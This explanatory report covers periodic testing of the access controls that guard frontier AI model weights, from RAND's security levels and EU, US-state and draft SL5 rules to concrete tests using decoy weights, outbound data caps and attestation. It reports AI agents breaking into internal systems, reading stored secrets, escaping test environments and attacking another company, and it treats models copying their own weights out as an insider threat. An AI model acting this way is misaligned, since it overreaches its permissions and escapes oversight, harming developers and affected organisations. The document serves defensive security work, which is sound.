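# Periodic testing of access controls on frontier AI model weights

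## What are model weights, what restricts access to them, and why do the restrictions need re-testing?

Periodic testing of access controls on model weights means checking, at intervals, whether the restrictions that keep people and programs from copying an AI model still work. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model without asking the developer. An access control is any technical, physical or organisational restriction on who or what can read, copy or change the weights, such as a locked door or a rule that two people must approve a copy. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems,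 by a person or by a model.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so there is no access to restrict. This report covers weights that developers keep private, especially those of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### The files and where they lie

The size of the file depends on how many weights a model has and how many bits store each one. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each, or half a terabyte when rounded to 4 bits. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the frontier models of its day in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, but an attacker may not need to copy that much data. RAND warns that a 4-bit copy still performs decently, and that in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises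 security teams to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting limits on outgoing data.

A model's weights usually exist in more than one copy. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff adapt and study it, the company's internal deployment, the public service that answers customers, and the premises of outside organisations that run the model themselves. Backups add more copies. Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, happens on rented chips, in shared data centres and across many locations.

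Some copies of the weights are unplanned. Researchers may put the weights on a separate server to work with them, and Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that some were still on researchers' laptops. A tester who examines only the main data centre will miss the copies on laptops.

A developer can change a leaked password, but it cannot undo the theft of model weights, because the thief has a copy and can make more. When a developer offers a model only through its own service, it can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with accounts that misused its Claude models. It can do neither when someone runs the stolen model on their own machines. Thiergart points out that a thief can also remove the safety training, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that the thief can pass the altered model on to others.

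There is also an economic incentive to steal weights, because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words once someone has the weights.

### The layers of control

The outermost restriction is a list of the people and programs that may use the weights, each with the least access their work requires. For a developer that wants to keep out criminal groups and disloyal staff, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of RAND's interviewees said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary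 or unworkable. Programs need limits too. In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Authentication confirms that a request comes from someone on the list. Staff use a password and a hardware key, a small device that proves who holds it, and must use the key again if about a minute has passed since the last check. Two people must also approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve a complete new copy of the weights, such as one for another data centre.

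Encryption makes the stored file useless to anyone without the key, so the keys need protection too and should be kept in a separate management system that never stores them in readable form. Encryption ordinarily doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing, in which the chip shields the data it is working on, would reduce this exposure. In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technique was not yet ready for production. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked introducing it as the fourth most important task in AI security, so it is probably far from universal.

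An isolated network has no connection to the outside. Staff can work freely inside it, but they can't carry electronics in or out and can take away only what they remember or write down. Most commercial use can't happen there because customers reach the model over the internet.

For systems that must stay connected, an outbound data cap limits how fast data can leave. One of RAND's examples is a channel that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take some 285 years to copy out, and a tenth of it (the discounted size) some 29. Another example allows far more, with one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and at most 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could send out 50 gigabytes a month, enough to copy the discounted 100 gigabytes in two months. RAND also suggests limiting all output to 1 per cent of the weights per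 year. For a one-terabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, which 50 accounts using their full quotas would reach within a week. A tester therefore has to know which of these limits the developer means to keep, and has to count the accounts as well as measure the cap. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps in general. Some thought them very effective and not very disruptive to work, while others thought them useless and ruinous to legitimate research. Against intelligence agencies, RAND wants the limit enforced by hardware, not software.

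Physical entry matters because the weights are stored on servers in a building. RAND asks for at least two locked or staffed entrances between any public space and the servers, frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, for example), and routine searches for unauthorised devices. Logs record every sensitive action and cannot be edited afterwards, and unusual traffic triggers alarms. A developer can also leave a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to look, so that any access raises an alert, though many experts believe such traps do not work.

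For its higher levels of protection, RAND wants several of these layers to be independent, meaning each should still work if all the others fail. Testers then test each layer separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system.

### Attackers and security levels

How strong the layers must be depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class a system should withstand. The table also gives the tests RAND adds at each level. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, and a red team is a group authorised to attack the controls as a real adversary would.

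| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's claim | Independent layers | Testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | likely stops them | none specified | internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | likely stops most | none specified | external review and penetration test |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | likely stops them | 2 | continuous penetration testing; a well-funded outside red team with employee credentials |
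| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state groups and intelligence agencies | likely stops most | 4 | automated and manual attempts to copy the weights out |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most | 8 | search for vulnerabilities nobody yet knows |

The top of the scale is worded cautiously because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and its experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the levels are meant for calibration, not as a standard or a compliance regime.

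The levels are based on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that cover people and buildings as well as software. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 attackers but available to states. Strength in one category does not make up for neglect in another, and a thorough test of a developer's login system does not show whether its guards are effective.

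### Why a past result expires

Passing a test shows that access controls worked on the day they were tested, but the result becomes less useful over time, partly because the controls change. An engineer may change teams and keep the old permissions, a contractor's account may stay active after the contract ends, or a product team may open a new interface to the model. None of these changes requires an attacker, and RAND expects them. Under its measures, the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need, searches the network for copies that break the rules, and compares the running software with a protected reference copy, since even an honest mistake in that software weakens security.

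According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting frontier developers' internal models, access that Anthropic had given a contractor reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day of its restricted release in April 2026. The reports concern access to the model, not copying of its weights. Still, a test from before the contractor arrived cannot rule out this fairly ordinary kind of lapse, in which one party's legitimate access lets another party in. A forgotten account, which remains until somebody looks for it, is the plainest example of a fixed failure mode, a way of failing that does not depend on what the tester checks.

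Attackers also improve while the controls stay the same. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, down from every eight. At that rate, a developer that tests once a year would face AI systems with eight times the measured capability by the next test. That need not mean eight times the danger, but it makes a year a long time between tests.

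In autumn 2026, AI tools helped researchers exploit serious, newly discovered vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a news digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. If a server running PHP had passed its test in September, that result would have been weaker evidence that it was secure by November, even if the server hadn't changed. The US director of national intelligence said that an outage at the National Security Agency followed the patching of these flaws, and both the agency and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that rushed fixes had temporarily overwhelmed systems. Advances in attack methods thus force hurried changes to defences, and access controls can easily drift during those changes.

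An attacker can find out what the developer defends and tests, then pick another route or another time. Defenses against attackers who adapt this way therefore need a different kind of test from the one that finds stale permissions, such as those of a forgotten account.

### Thefts on record and the current state of protection

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These statements can both be true if a leak by someone who had received the file does not count as theft, though the outcome for the developer is much the same.

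The near-empty record is not strong evidence of safety either. RAND notes that most operations by capable, persistent attackers run for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (*US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT*, International Business Times UK, 2026). A rival can extract capabilities without copying the weights, by training its own model to imitate another's answers. RAND includes such imitation among its 38 vectors, but a test of access to the weight file will not detect it. In October, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a criminal case against an OpenAI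 engineer. The charge alone does not establish that anything was stolen or that weights were involved.

Outsiders mostly have to estimate how well developers protect their weights today. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. Her remark about laptops fits the low end, because RAND's SL2 already forbids weights on local devices. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4-type measures, namely allowing only approved programs to run and capping outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces the cap in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. If the SL3 estimate is right, these companies can expect to stop criminals and disloyal staff but not a foreign intelligence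 agency. Both estimates are individual judgements about overall security and did not come from tests.

### Review, audit and test

People use "security assessment" for activities that produce quite different evidence. In a design review of the outbound data cap, for example, experts read the plans and code and judge whether the cap would hold if engineers built it as designed. In an audit, reviewers check the records to see who may raise the limit, who raised it last month, and whether two people approved. In a test, someone tries to send out decoy weights, a worthless file of the right size and format, and watches whether the cap stops the file and the alarm goes off.

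A review can catch a flaw before there is anything to test, and an audit can cover a whole year where a test covers an afternoon. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted treated auditing and attack as separate jobs, ranking protocols for security audits seventh in importance and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. (The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells both services.) But the design can be sound and the records flawless even if an engineer switched off a cap on data transfers this morning to move a large file, and only a test of the cap would reveal that.

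## What tests do laws, standards and company policies already require?

Almost no rule requires a developer to try to steal its own weights at a fixed interval. The closest rules are in a European code of practice, a draft standard for SL5, three US state laws and the companies' own safety policies. When these documents call for an attack on the defences, they tend to use an adjective such as "frequent" or let the developer choose the interval. The numbers they give mostly apply to lists, paperwork or background checks.

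| Rule | Check | How often | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | who and what may reach the weights | at least every 6 months | audit |
| EU Code of Practice | outside security review | "regular" | review |
| EU Code of Practice | red-teaming of network and physical access | "frequent" | test |
| EU Code of Practice | personnel integrity testing | "periodic" | test |
| EU Code of Practice | the developer's whole risk framework | every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | review |
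| SL5 Standard, draft 0.1 | attempts to copy data out | the developer decides | test |
| SL5 Standard, draft 0.1 | rescreening of staff | every 18 months (lowest tier) to 13 months (highest) | background check |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | the developer's published safety framework | every year | review |
| Illinois SB 315 | independent audit | every year from 2028 | audit |

### The EU Code of Practice

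The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, spells out what that involves. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers weights. Meta is not on the list and would have to show compliance another way.

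Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This is close to the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. In the Code, insider threats include accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

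The minimum does not mention foreign intelligence agencies. A developer has to add them to its goal if it expects them to attack, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. This choice affects every later test, because a red team imitates the attackers listed in the goal. If the goal covers only the minimum, a red team of ten skilled people with a million euros is sufficient, and the developer learns little about what a state could do.

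The Code sets a specific interval for only one of its checks on weight security. Appendix 4.3 requires signatories to authorise each person and program that needs to reach the weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the authorisations at least every six months. A competent check should find a contractor's account left open after the contract ended, but an account that falls out of use the day after a check can stay open for six months. The check is an audit rather than a test, because nobody tries to break in. It also relies on another requirement, a registry of every device and location that holds the weights, and will miss any copy that the registry omits.

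Appendix 4.5 covers tests that simulate attacks, but it doesn't set a numerical frequency for them. It asks for "frequent" red-teaming to validate network and physical access controls and find gaps, and for "periodic" personnel integrity testing to validate the defences against insiders. (The Code does not describe an integrity test; one might involve a staged bribe.) It also asks for bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but only for public-facing systems. The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "regular", "frequent" or "periodic". A company that red-teams its data centres every other year could therefore claim to do so frequently, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue over what the word means.

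The "regular" outside reviews are also conditional, because their stated purpose is to validate the developer's security measures if its own expertise is inadequate. A large developer with a strong security team could therefore argue that it needs no outside review, even though such developers have the weights most worth stealing.

The same document is far more specific about evaluations of a model's capabilities. It suggests at least 20 business days for most of them, lists qualifications for the evaluators, and requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It has no comparable detail on how much time a red team should get to attack the weight storage or what the team should hand over afterwards.

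The vagueness has some justification, because one fixed interval would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. The Code's principle of proportionality ties the depth of scrutiny to the size of the risk, and Measure 6.2 lets developers phase in protections as their models become more capable. But a minimum frequency for red-teaming would still let developers test more often, just as the six-month rule lets them check more often.

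A signatory may replace any listed measure, including the half-yearly review, with an alternative that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on these models. For example, a developer could replace the review with software that withdraws unused permissions every night, which would probably be an improvement as long as someone tests the software.

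The Code exempts a private model from its security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Under this exemption, a developer's duty to test can lapse when another company releases a more capable open model. Whoever keeps the test schedule therefore has to track open models and judge "less capable" carefully, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger in a dangerous speciality.

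### Reports and incidents under the Code

Two reporting duties give the developer reason to revisit weight security between tests. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that describes the Security Goal, the protections and how they meet the goal, along with any available reports from outside security reviews. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of action have not changed, or if a more capable model will follow within a month.

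The first of these exceptions fits weight security badly, because controls decay and attackers improve even when the model stays the same. The Code partly covers this. A developer must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, and must reassess its whole framework at least once a year. A change or incident can trigger either check before the next scheduled one, and Samwald and colleagues give mitigations that have become materially less effective as an example of grounds for reassessing the framework. However, somebody must first notice that the mitigations have weakened, which is the purpose of testing.

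If weights are exfiltrated, Measure 9.3 requires the developer to send a first report to the AI Office within five days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Code counts unauthorised access to the weights in their secure storage as exfiltration, even if nothing is copied, and whether the access is by a person or by the model itself. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the five-day period. However, the period starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline has no effect on undetected thefts, and the intelligence operations RAND describes can go unnoticed for years.

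### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover, and ask it to withdraw a model. Evaluating a model's capabilities doesn't show whether someone could steal its weights, and the listed powers do not include staging a break-in at the developer.

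So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests to this large group concerned copyright and training data, while a separate set, to recipients the Commission has not named, concerned safety and security. In the security requests, the Commission asks how a laboratory would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It also asks what access outside evaluators get and what the laboratory does with their recommendations. A provider can answer the question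 about theft by describing its controls, and it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. The press accounts do not suggest that the Commission asked for the result of an attempted theft.

In October the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and wanted more information. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that companies do file incident reports but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases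 from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, a reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident offers limited protection against a model that copies its own weights.

The replies to the August requests were still being analysed in early November, and Virkkunen said formal investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by 24 November civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

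A legal dispute over the October questions could matter for the security of weights. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the experts Hardwareluxx refers to doubt that it covers the break-outs. But a Commission official took the view that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Someone could also steal a model before its release, when it may be most valuable. The Code's security commitment covers a model's whole life, including development, so signatories have promised to protect weights even before release, when the Commission's power to enforce the Act is uncertain.

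### State laws in the US and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, but the developer decides whether that description includes any tests. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, promising specific tests, such as quarterly red-teaming, creates a legal risk that a vaguer framework avoids.

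California also gives developers more time than the EU does to report a theft of weights. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied the weights, the theft would not qualify when it happened and might never qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and works in much the same way, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It too requires developers to describe their security but not to test it by attacking it.

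Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. However, an audit need not involve a test, and an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its written framework will look at the weights only as far as the framework mentions them. Whether the audits reveal anything about resistance to theft will depend heavily on what the auditors are allowed to try, and proposals differ on this.

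At the federal level, the only commitment is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor could ask a company to demonstrate that its weights are hard to steal, but the company could refuse because the accord has no legal force.

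### The draft SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding draft, contains the most direct call for an attempted theft as a test. Its requirements are for developers that want to withstand the most capable states. The non-profit task force behind it, which has drawn on security staff from several frontier laboratories, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The attacker in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts spending years and up to a billion dollars, with a hundred times the people and roughly a thousand times the budget of the outside group in the EU Code.

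The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls contain blanks, such as a frequency, for each organisation to fill in. Control SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests, with a blank for how often to test. Thiergart and colleagues fill in many blanks elsewhere but leave this one empty, so a developer can choose its own frequency and could satisfy the wording by testing once every five years.

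Their own guidance on this control is about prevention. It recommends an outbound data cap enforced by hardware, monitoring for messages hidden inside permitted traffic, and analysis of unusual flows. They treat the cap as the protection that still works when the others fail or nobody notices the attack. They leave open how often someone should check the cap, which is odd given how much depends on it.

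The draft is more specific about staff, whom it sorts into five tiers by their access to the weights and to critical systems. It has the organisation repeat background checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. A move to a more sensitive job, or a warning sign from continuous monitoring, triggers a new check at once. The organisation also reviews the tier of each position and the access agreements that staff sign every year. The interval for the highest tier is not much shorter, even though those staff handle the weights themselves. The draft relies on other safeguards for them, including closer monitoring, a requirement for two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive rooms, and approval by two people for operations on the weights.

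The draft's hardware checks are less regular. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned software. These tests have a clear pass or fail, but they take place before the chips go into service. The draft calls for later physical inspections of critical components "periodically", and it sets no interval for reviewing the list of programs that may run next to the weights.

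This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, while a developer can draw up a test schedule much later. The task force plans to combine the draft with existing US frameworks for high-security systems, which could supply some of the missing test frequencies. It had not done so by June 2026, when it apparently last updated the text, still as version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

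### What the companies promise

Developers also make commitments in their own safety policies, which they can rewrite when they choose. The versions published in 2025 contained little on testing the security of weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went furthest. For models that needed its third tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, it envisaged periodic, independent testing by expert red-teamers and an audit of whether a sample of the controls worked in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for outside auditors to validate security controls regularly. Like the EU Code, both policies left the interval between checks unspecified.

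The other three policies described the degree of protection more than how to test it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on which dangerous capability a model reached. A red team can at least use the recommended level to decide which attackers to imitate. xAI's Risk Management Framework aimed to keep critical information about its models safe from a motivated attacker without state backing, which is roughly the EU minimum. Meta's Frontier AI Framework limited access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts and promised protection against hacking and exfiltration as far as technically feasible.

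Two of these policies came under revision in 2026. In February, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Security tests therefore matter less than before, when a bad enough result could have obliged Anthropic to pause. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

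If a company that signed the EU Code changes its own policy, the Code's call for frequent red-teaming still applies unless the company withdraws its signature.

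## How can a test show that access controls work?

A test needs a claim that it could disprove. "Our weights are secure" is too vague, because no particular result would clearly contradict it. "No single employee can copy the weights" is better, because one employee copying them would disprove it. The developer still has to define the terms. "Employee" should include contractors, administrators and senior executives. "Single" means that the person has no accomplice, though they may have several accounts. "Copy" has to include partial copies, since these may be worth stealing, and "the weights" has to include backups and the versions that researchers work on.

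The next step is to split the claim into statements that a tester can check one by one. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) does this for companies that handle sensitive US government data. Under its procedure for accounts with special privileges, the tester checks whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether the holders use an ordinary account for ordinary work. The order matters because a tester cannot check that the right people hold the accounts until the organisation has written down who those people are.

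The claim about a single employee splits up in much the same way:

| What must be true | Check | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | compare the register of copies with a search of all storage | a copy missing from the register |
| Only people on the authorisation list can reach a copy | compare the list with what each account can actually do | an account with access whose owner is not on the list |
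| Nobody on the list can make a copy alone | request a copy from a test account without a second approval | the system grants the request |
| Nobody can be their own second approver | match approver accounts to people | one person controls two of the accounts |
| Nobody can remove these restrictions alone | request a change to the approval rule from a test account | the change takes effect |

Passing tests support the claim, but a single refuting result disproves it. Ross and Pillitteri describe an assurance case as a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true. That argument depends on the list of statements being complete. If the table leaves out a route to the weights, every row can pass and the claim can still be false.

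An assessor records each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and uses "other than satisfied" also when there was not enough information to decide. An assessor who could not examine the backup servers therefore cannot report that the backups passed.

### Examine, interview and test

The procedures of Ross and Pillitteri derive from SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls that NIST (2022), the US standards institute, publishes alongside its catalogue of controls. The guide gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings or activities; interviewing the people involved; and testing a control by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing the result with the expected one.

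If a rule requires two people to approve any copy of the weights, an assessor might examine last quarter's approval records and find two signatures on every request. A test might also show that the system blocks a request with only one signature. But in an interview, an approver might admit that she signs whatever a certain colleague sends her. Her signature would then be no check on his requests, and only the interview would reveal this.

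The assessor also chooses how deeply to look and how many items to include. *800-53a*, an online summary of the guide, gives three grades for each, from basic to comprehensive. A comprehensive test assumes that the tester knows the system's internal design in detail, including the source code. This makes sense for weights because a well-funded attacker may have years to learn the design, while a testing team may have three weeks.

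The summary treats penetration testing as a way to find weaknesses and estimate how much effort an attacker would need, rather than as a way to verify controls. This distinction is useful because a developer can verify each layer with narrow tests that have a clear right answer, then have a red team try to combine any remaining weaknesses. The summary also notes that an organisation's overall protection may survive the failure of one control. RAND's stricter rule is better for layers that are supposed to be independent, because a developer that excuses a failed layer on the ground that others still hold has fewer layers than it claims.

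### Permissions and copies

The easiest test compares two lists. The authorisation list names who should have access to the weights, and software can extract from each storage system a list of who does, including accounts that inherit access through a group. NIST (2016) counts such automated checks as tests because they compare a desired state with an actual one. Any account that has access but is not on the authorisation list counts as a failure. Missing access for someone on the list does not, since it only inconveniences that person.

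A third list, from the personnel department, shows who has left or changed jobs since the last test. Ross and Pillitteri expect an organisation to set time limits for disabling inactive accounts and for telling account managers about departures and transfers. The tester can count the days each leaver's account stayed open after the person left and compare that with the limit. This would catch an account that stayed open for three weeks after its owner's contract ended and was closed the day before the test, which a comparison of current permissions would miss.

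The test should also cover copies of the weights. RAND recommends keeping a central inventory of the models in production and making regular backups, each recorded in the inventory. The tester searches the storage systems for files that are not in the inventory. A search by digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, finds only exact copies. A version of the weights rounded to fewer bits has a different fingerprint, so the search should also list very large files that no one can account for. The search will not find copies on a laptop that is switched off or a drive in a desk, so someone has to look for those in person.

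### Requests that the system should refuse

Recorded permissions can differ from what a system actually allows, so the tester also attempts actions that the system should block. The tester uses test accounts that resemble those of an engineer on an unrelated team, a contractor whose contract has ended, a program that serves customers, and an AI agent. From each account, the tester tries to read, copy and change a decoy with the same access settings as the real weights. The system should refuse and log each attempt.

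At least one attempt should come from an account that has permission, and it should succeed. Otherwise the tester cannot tell whether the other attempts failed because the control works or because the server was down.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) requires two people for sensitive operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them, and at least one of the two must belong to the highest of the five staff tiers. Testing this rule takes several requests. The system should refuse a request with no second approval, one that the requester approved from another account, one that two people from lower tiers approved, and one with an approval meant for a different operation. If the developer has an emergency procedure for when no second approver is available, the tester has to try that too, because it is a legitimate way around the rule.

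The draft suggests two ways to enforce the rule, which need different evidence. In an approval workflow, software must check for the second signature, and the test shows whether it does. With split knowledge, each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone, so the tester mainly needs to confirm that no complete key exists elsewhere, such as in a backup.

Testing whether approvers pay attention requires a separate request. The tester sends a real approver a request with an obviously inadequate reason and sees whether they approve it. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, and the tester can examine past approvals to see whether the same two people have been approving each other's requests throughout the year.

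### Decoy weights and the outbound data cap

To test the outbound data cap, someone has to try to send out a large file. The file must not be the real weights, so the tester can use decoy weights, which are random numbers kept in the same kind of storage as the real weights and under the same permissions. The decoy should also contain a marker that lets the developer recognise any copy that turns up later.

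The tester sends the decoy from inside the protected network and has to count the bytes at a machine outside, because a fault in the device that enforces the cap could also make the device's own count wrong. The whole file need not go out. Under RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour, a day's attempt should deliver at most 9.6 megabytes, and more than that is a failure. (The right limit depends on the harm a theft would cause.) If the developer means the limit to cover all accounts together, the tester has to send from several accounts at once, because the device may be applying the cap to each account separately. The tester should also switch the device off and on again and confirm that no traffic passes in the meantime.

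Every route by which weights could leave needs its own test. A requirement for defence suppliers listed on myctrl.tools calls for exfiltration tests at the network boundary at least every 12 months, covering both authorised and covert channels. Authorised channels are easy to overlook because people use them every day. The SL5 draft requires transfers too large for its cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Even a working cap cannot stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, so the test must also cover how drives are approved, logged and searched.

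Thiergart and colleagues base the cap on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs to send out. The tester can check this by comparing the size of the smallest version worth stealing with the amount of legitimate traffic in an ordinary month. If the two are close, the cap may give little protection even if it works as designed.

### Proof of what code is running

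Hardware attestation lets a chip prove what software it runs. As the chip starts up, it measures its own code and signs the measurements with a key that never leaves the hardware. A remote computer can check the signature without trusting the chip's host machine. If the remote computer holds the decryption key for the weights, it should release that key only to a chip with a valid proof.

The tester uses a chip that holds no weights. When the chip runs approved software, it should produce a valid proof and receive a key to a decoy. The chip should not run unsigned software at all. The remote computer should withhold the key if the software is an outdated version that the developer has withdrawn, or if the proof was saved from an earlier day. The tester has to check whether the key is released in each case, because a chip can produce valid proofs even if no other machine checks them.

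Developers can repeat the draft's acceptance tests for new chips on chips already in service, where software updates may have changed the result. But a valid proof only identifies the code, so an attestation test does not examine the risks that Thiergart and colleagues describe. They warn that current systems cannot prevent an attacker from combining individually approved operations to extract data. They add that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that the makers of commercial chips do not claim protection against physical attack.

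### Doors, guards and alarms

The draft describes the protected rooms in enough detail to base tests on. Every entrance and exit has two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person slipping through behind the first. Two authorised people must be in the room at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort. So a tester with an expired badge should not get in, and neither should one who follows closely behind an employee. If one of two authorised people leaves, an alarm should go off while the other is still in the room. If an escort walks away from a visitor, somebody should notice. Because a thief also has to get out, testers should try to leave with a device that the rules forbid.

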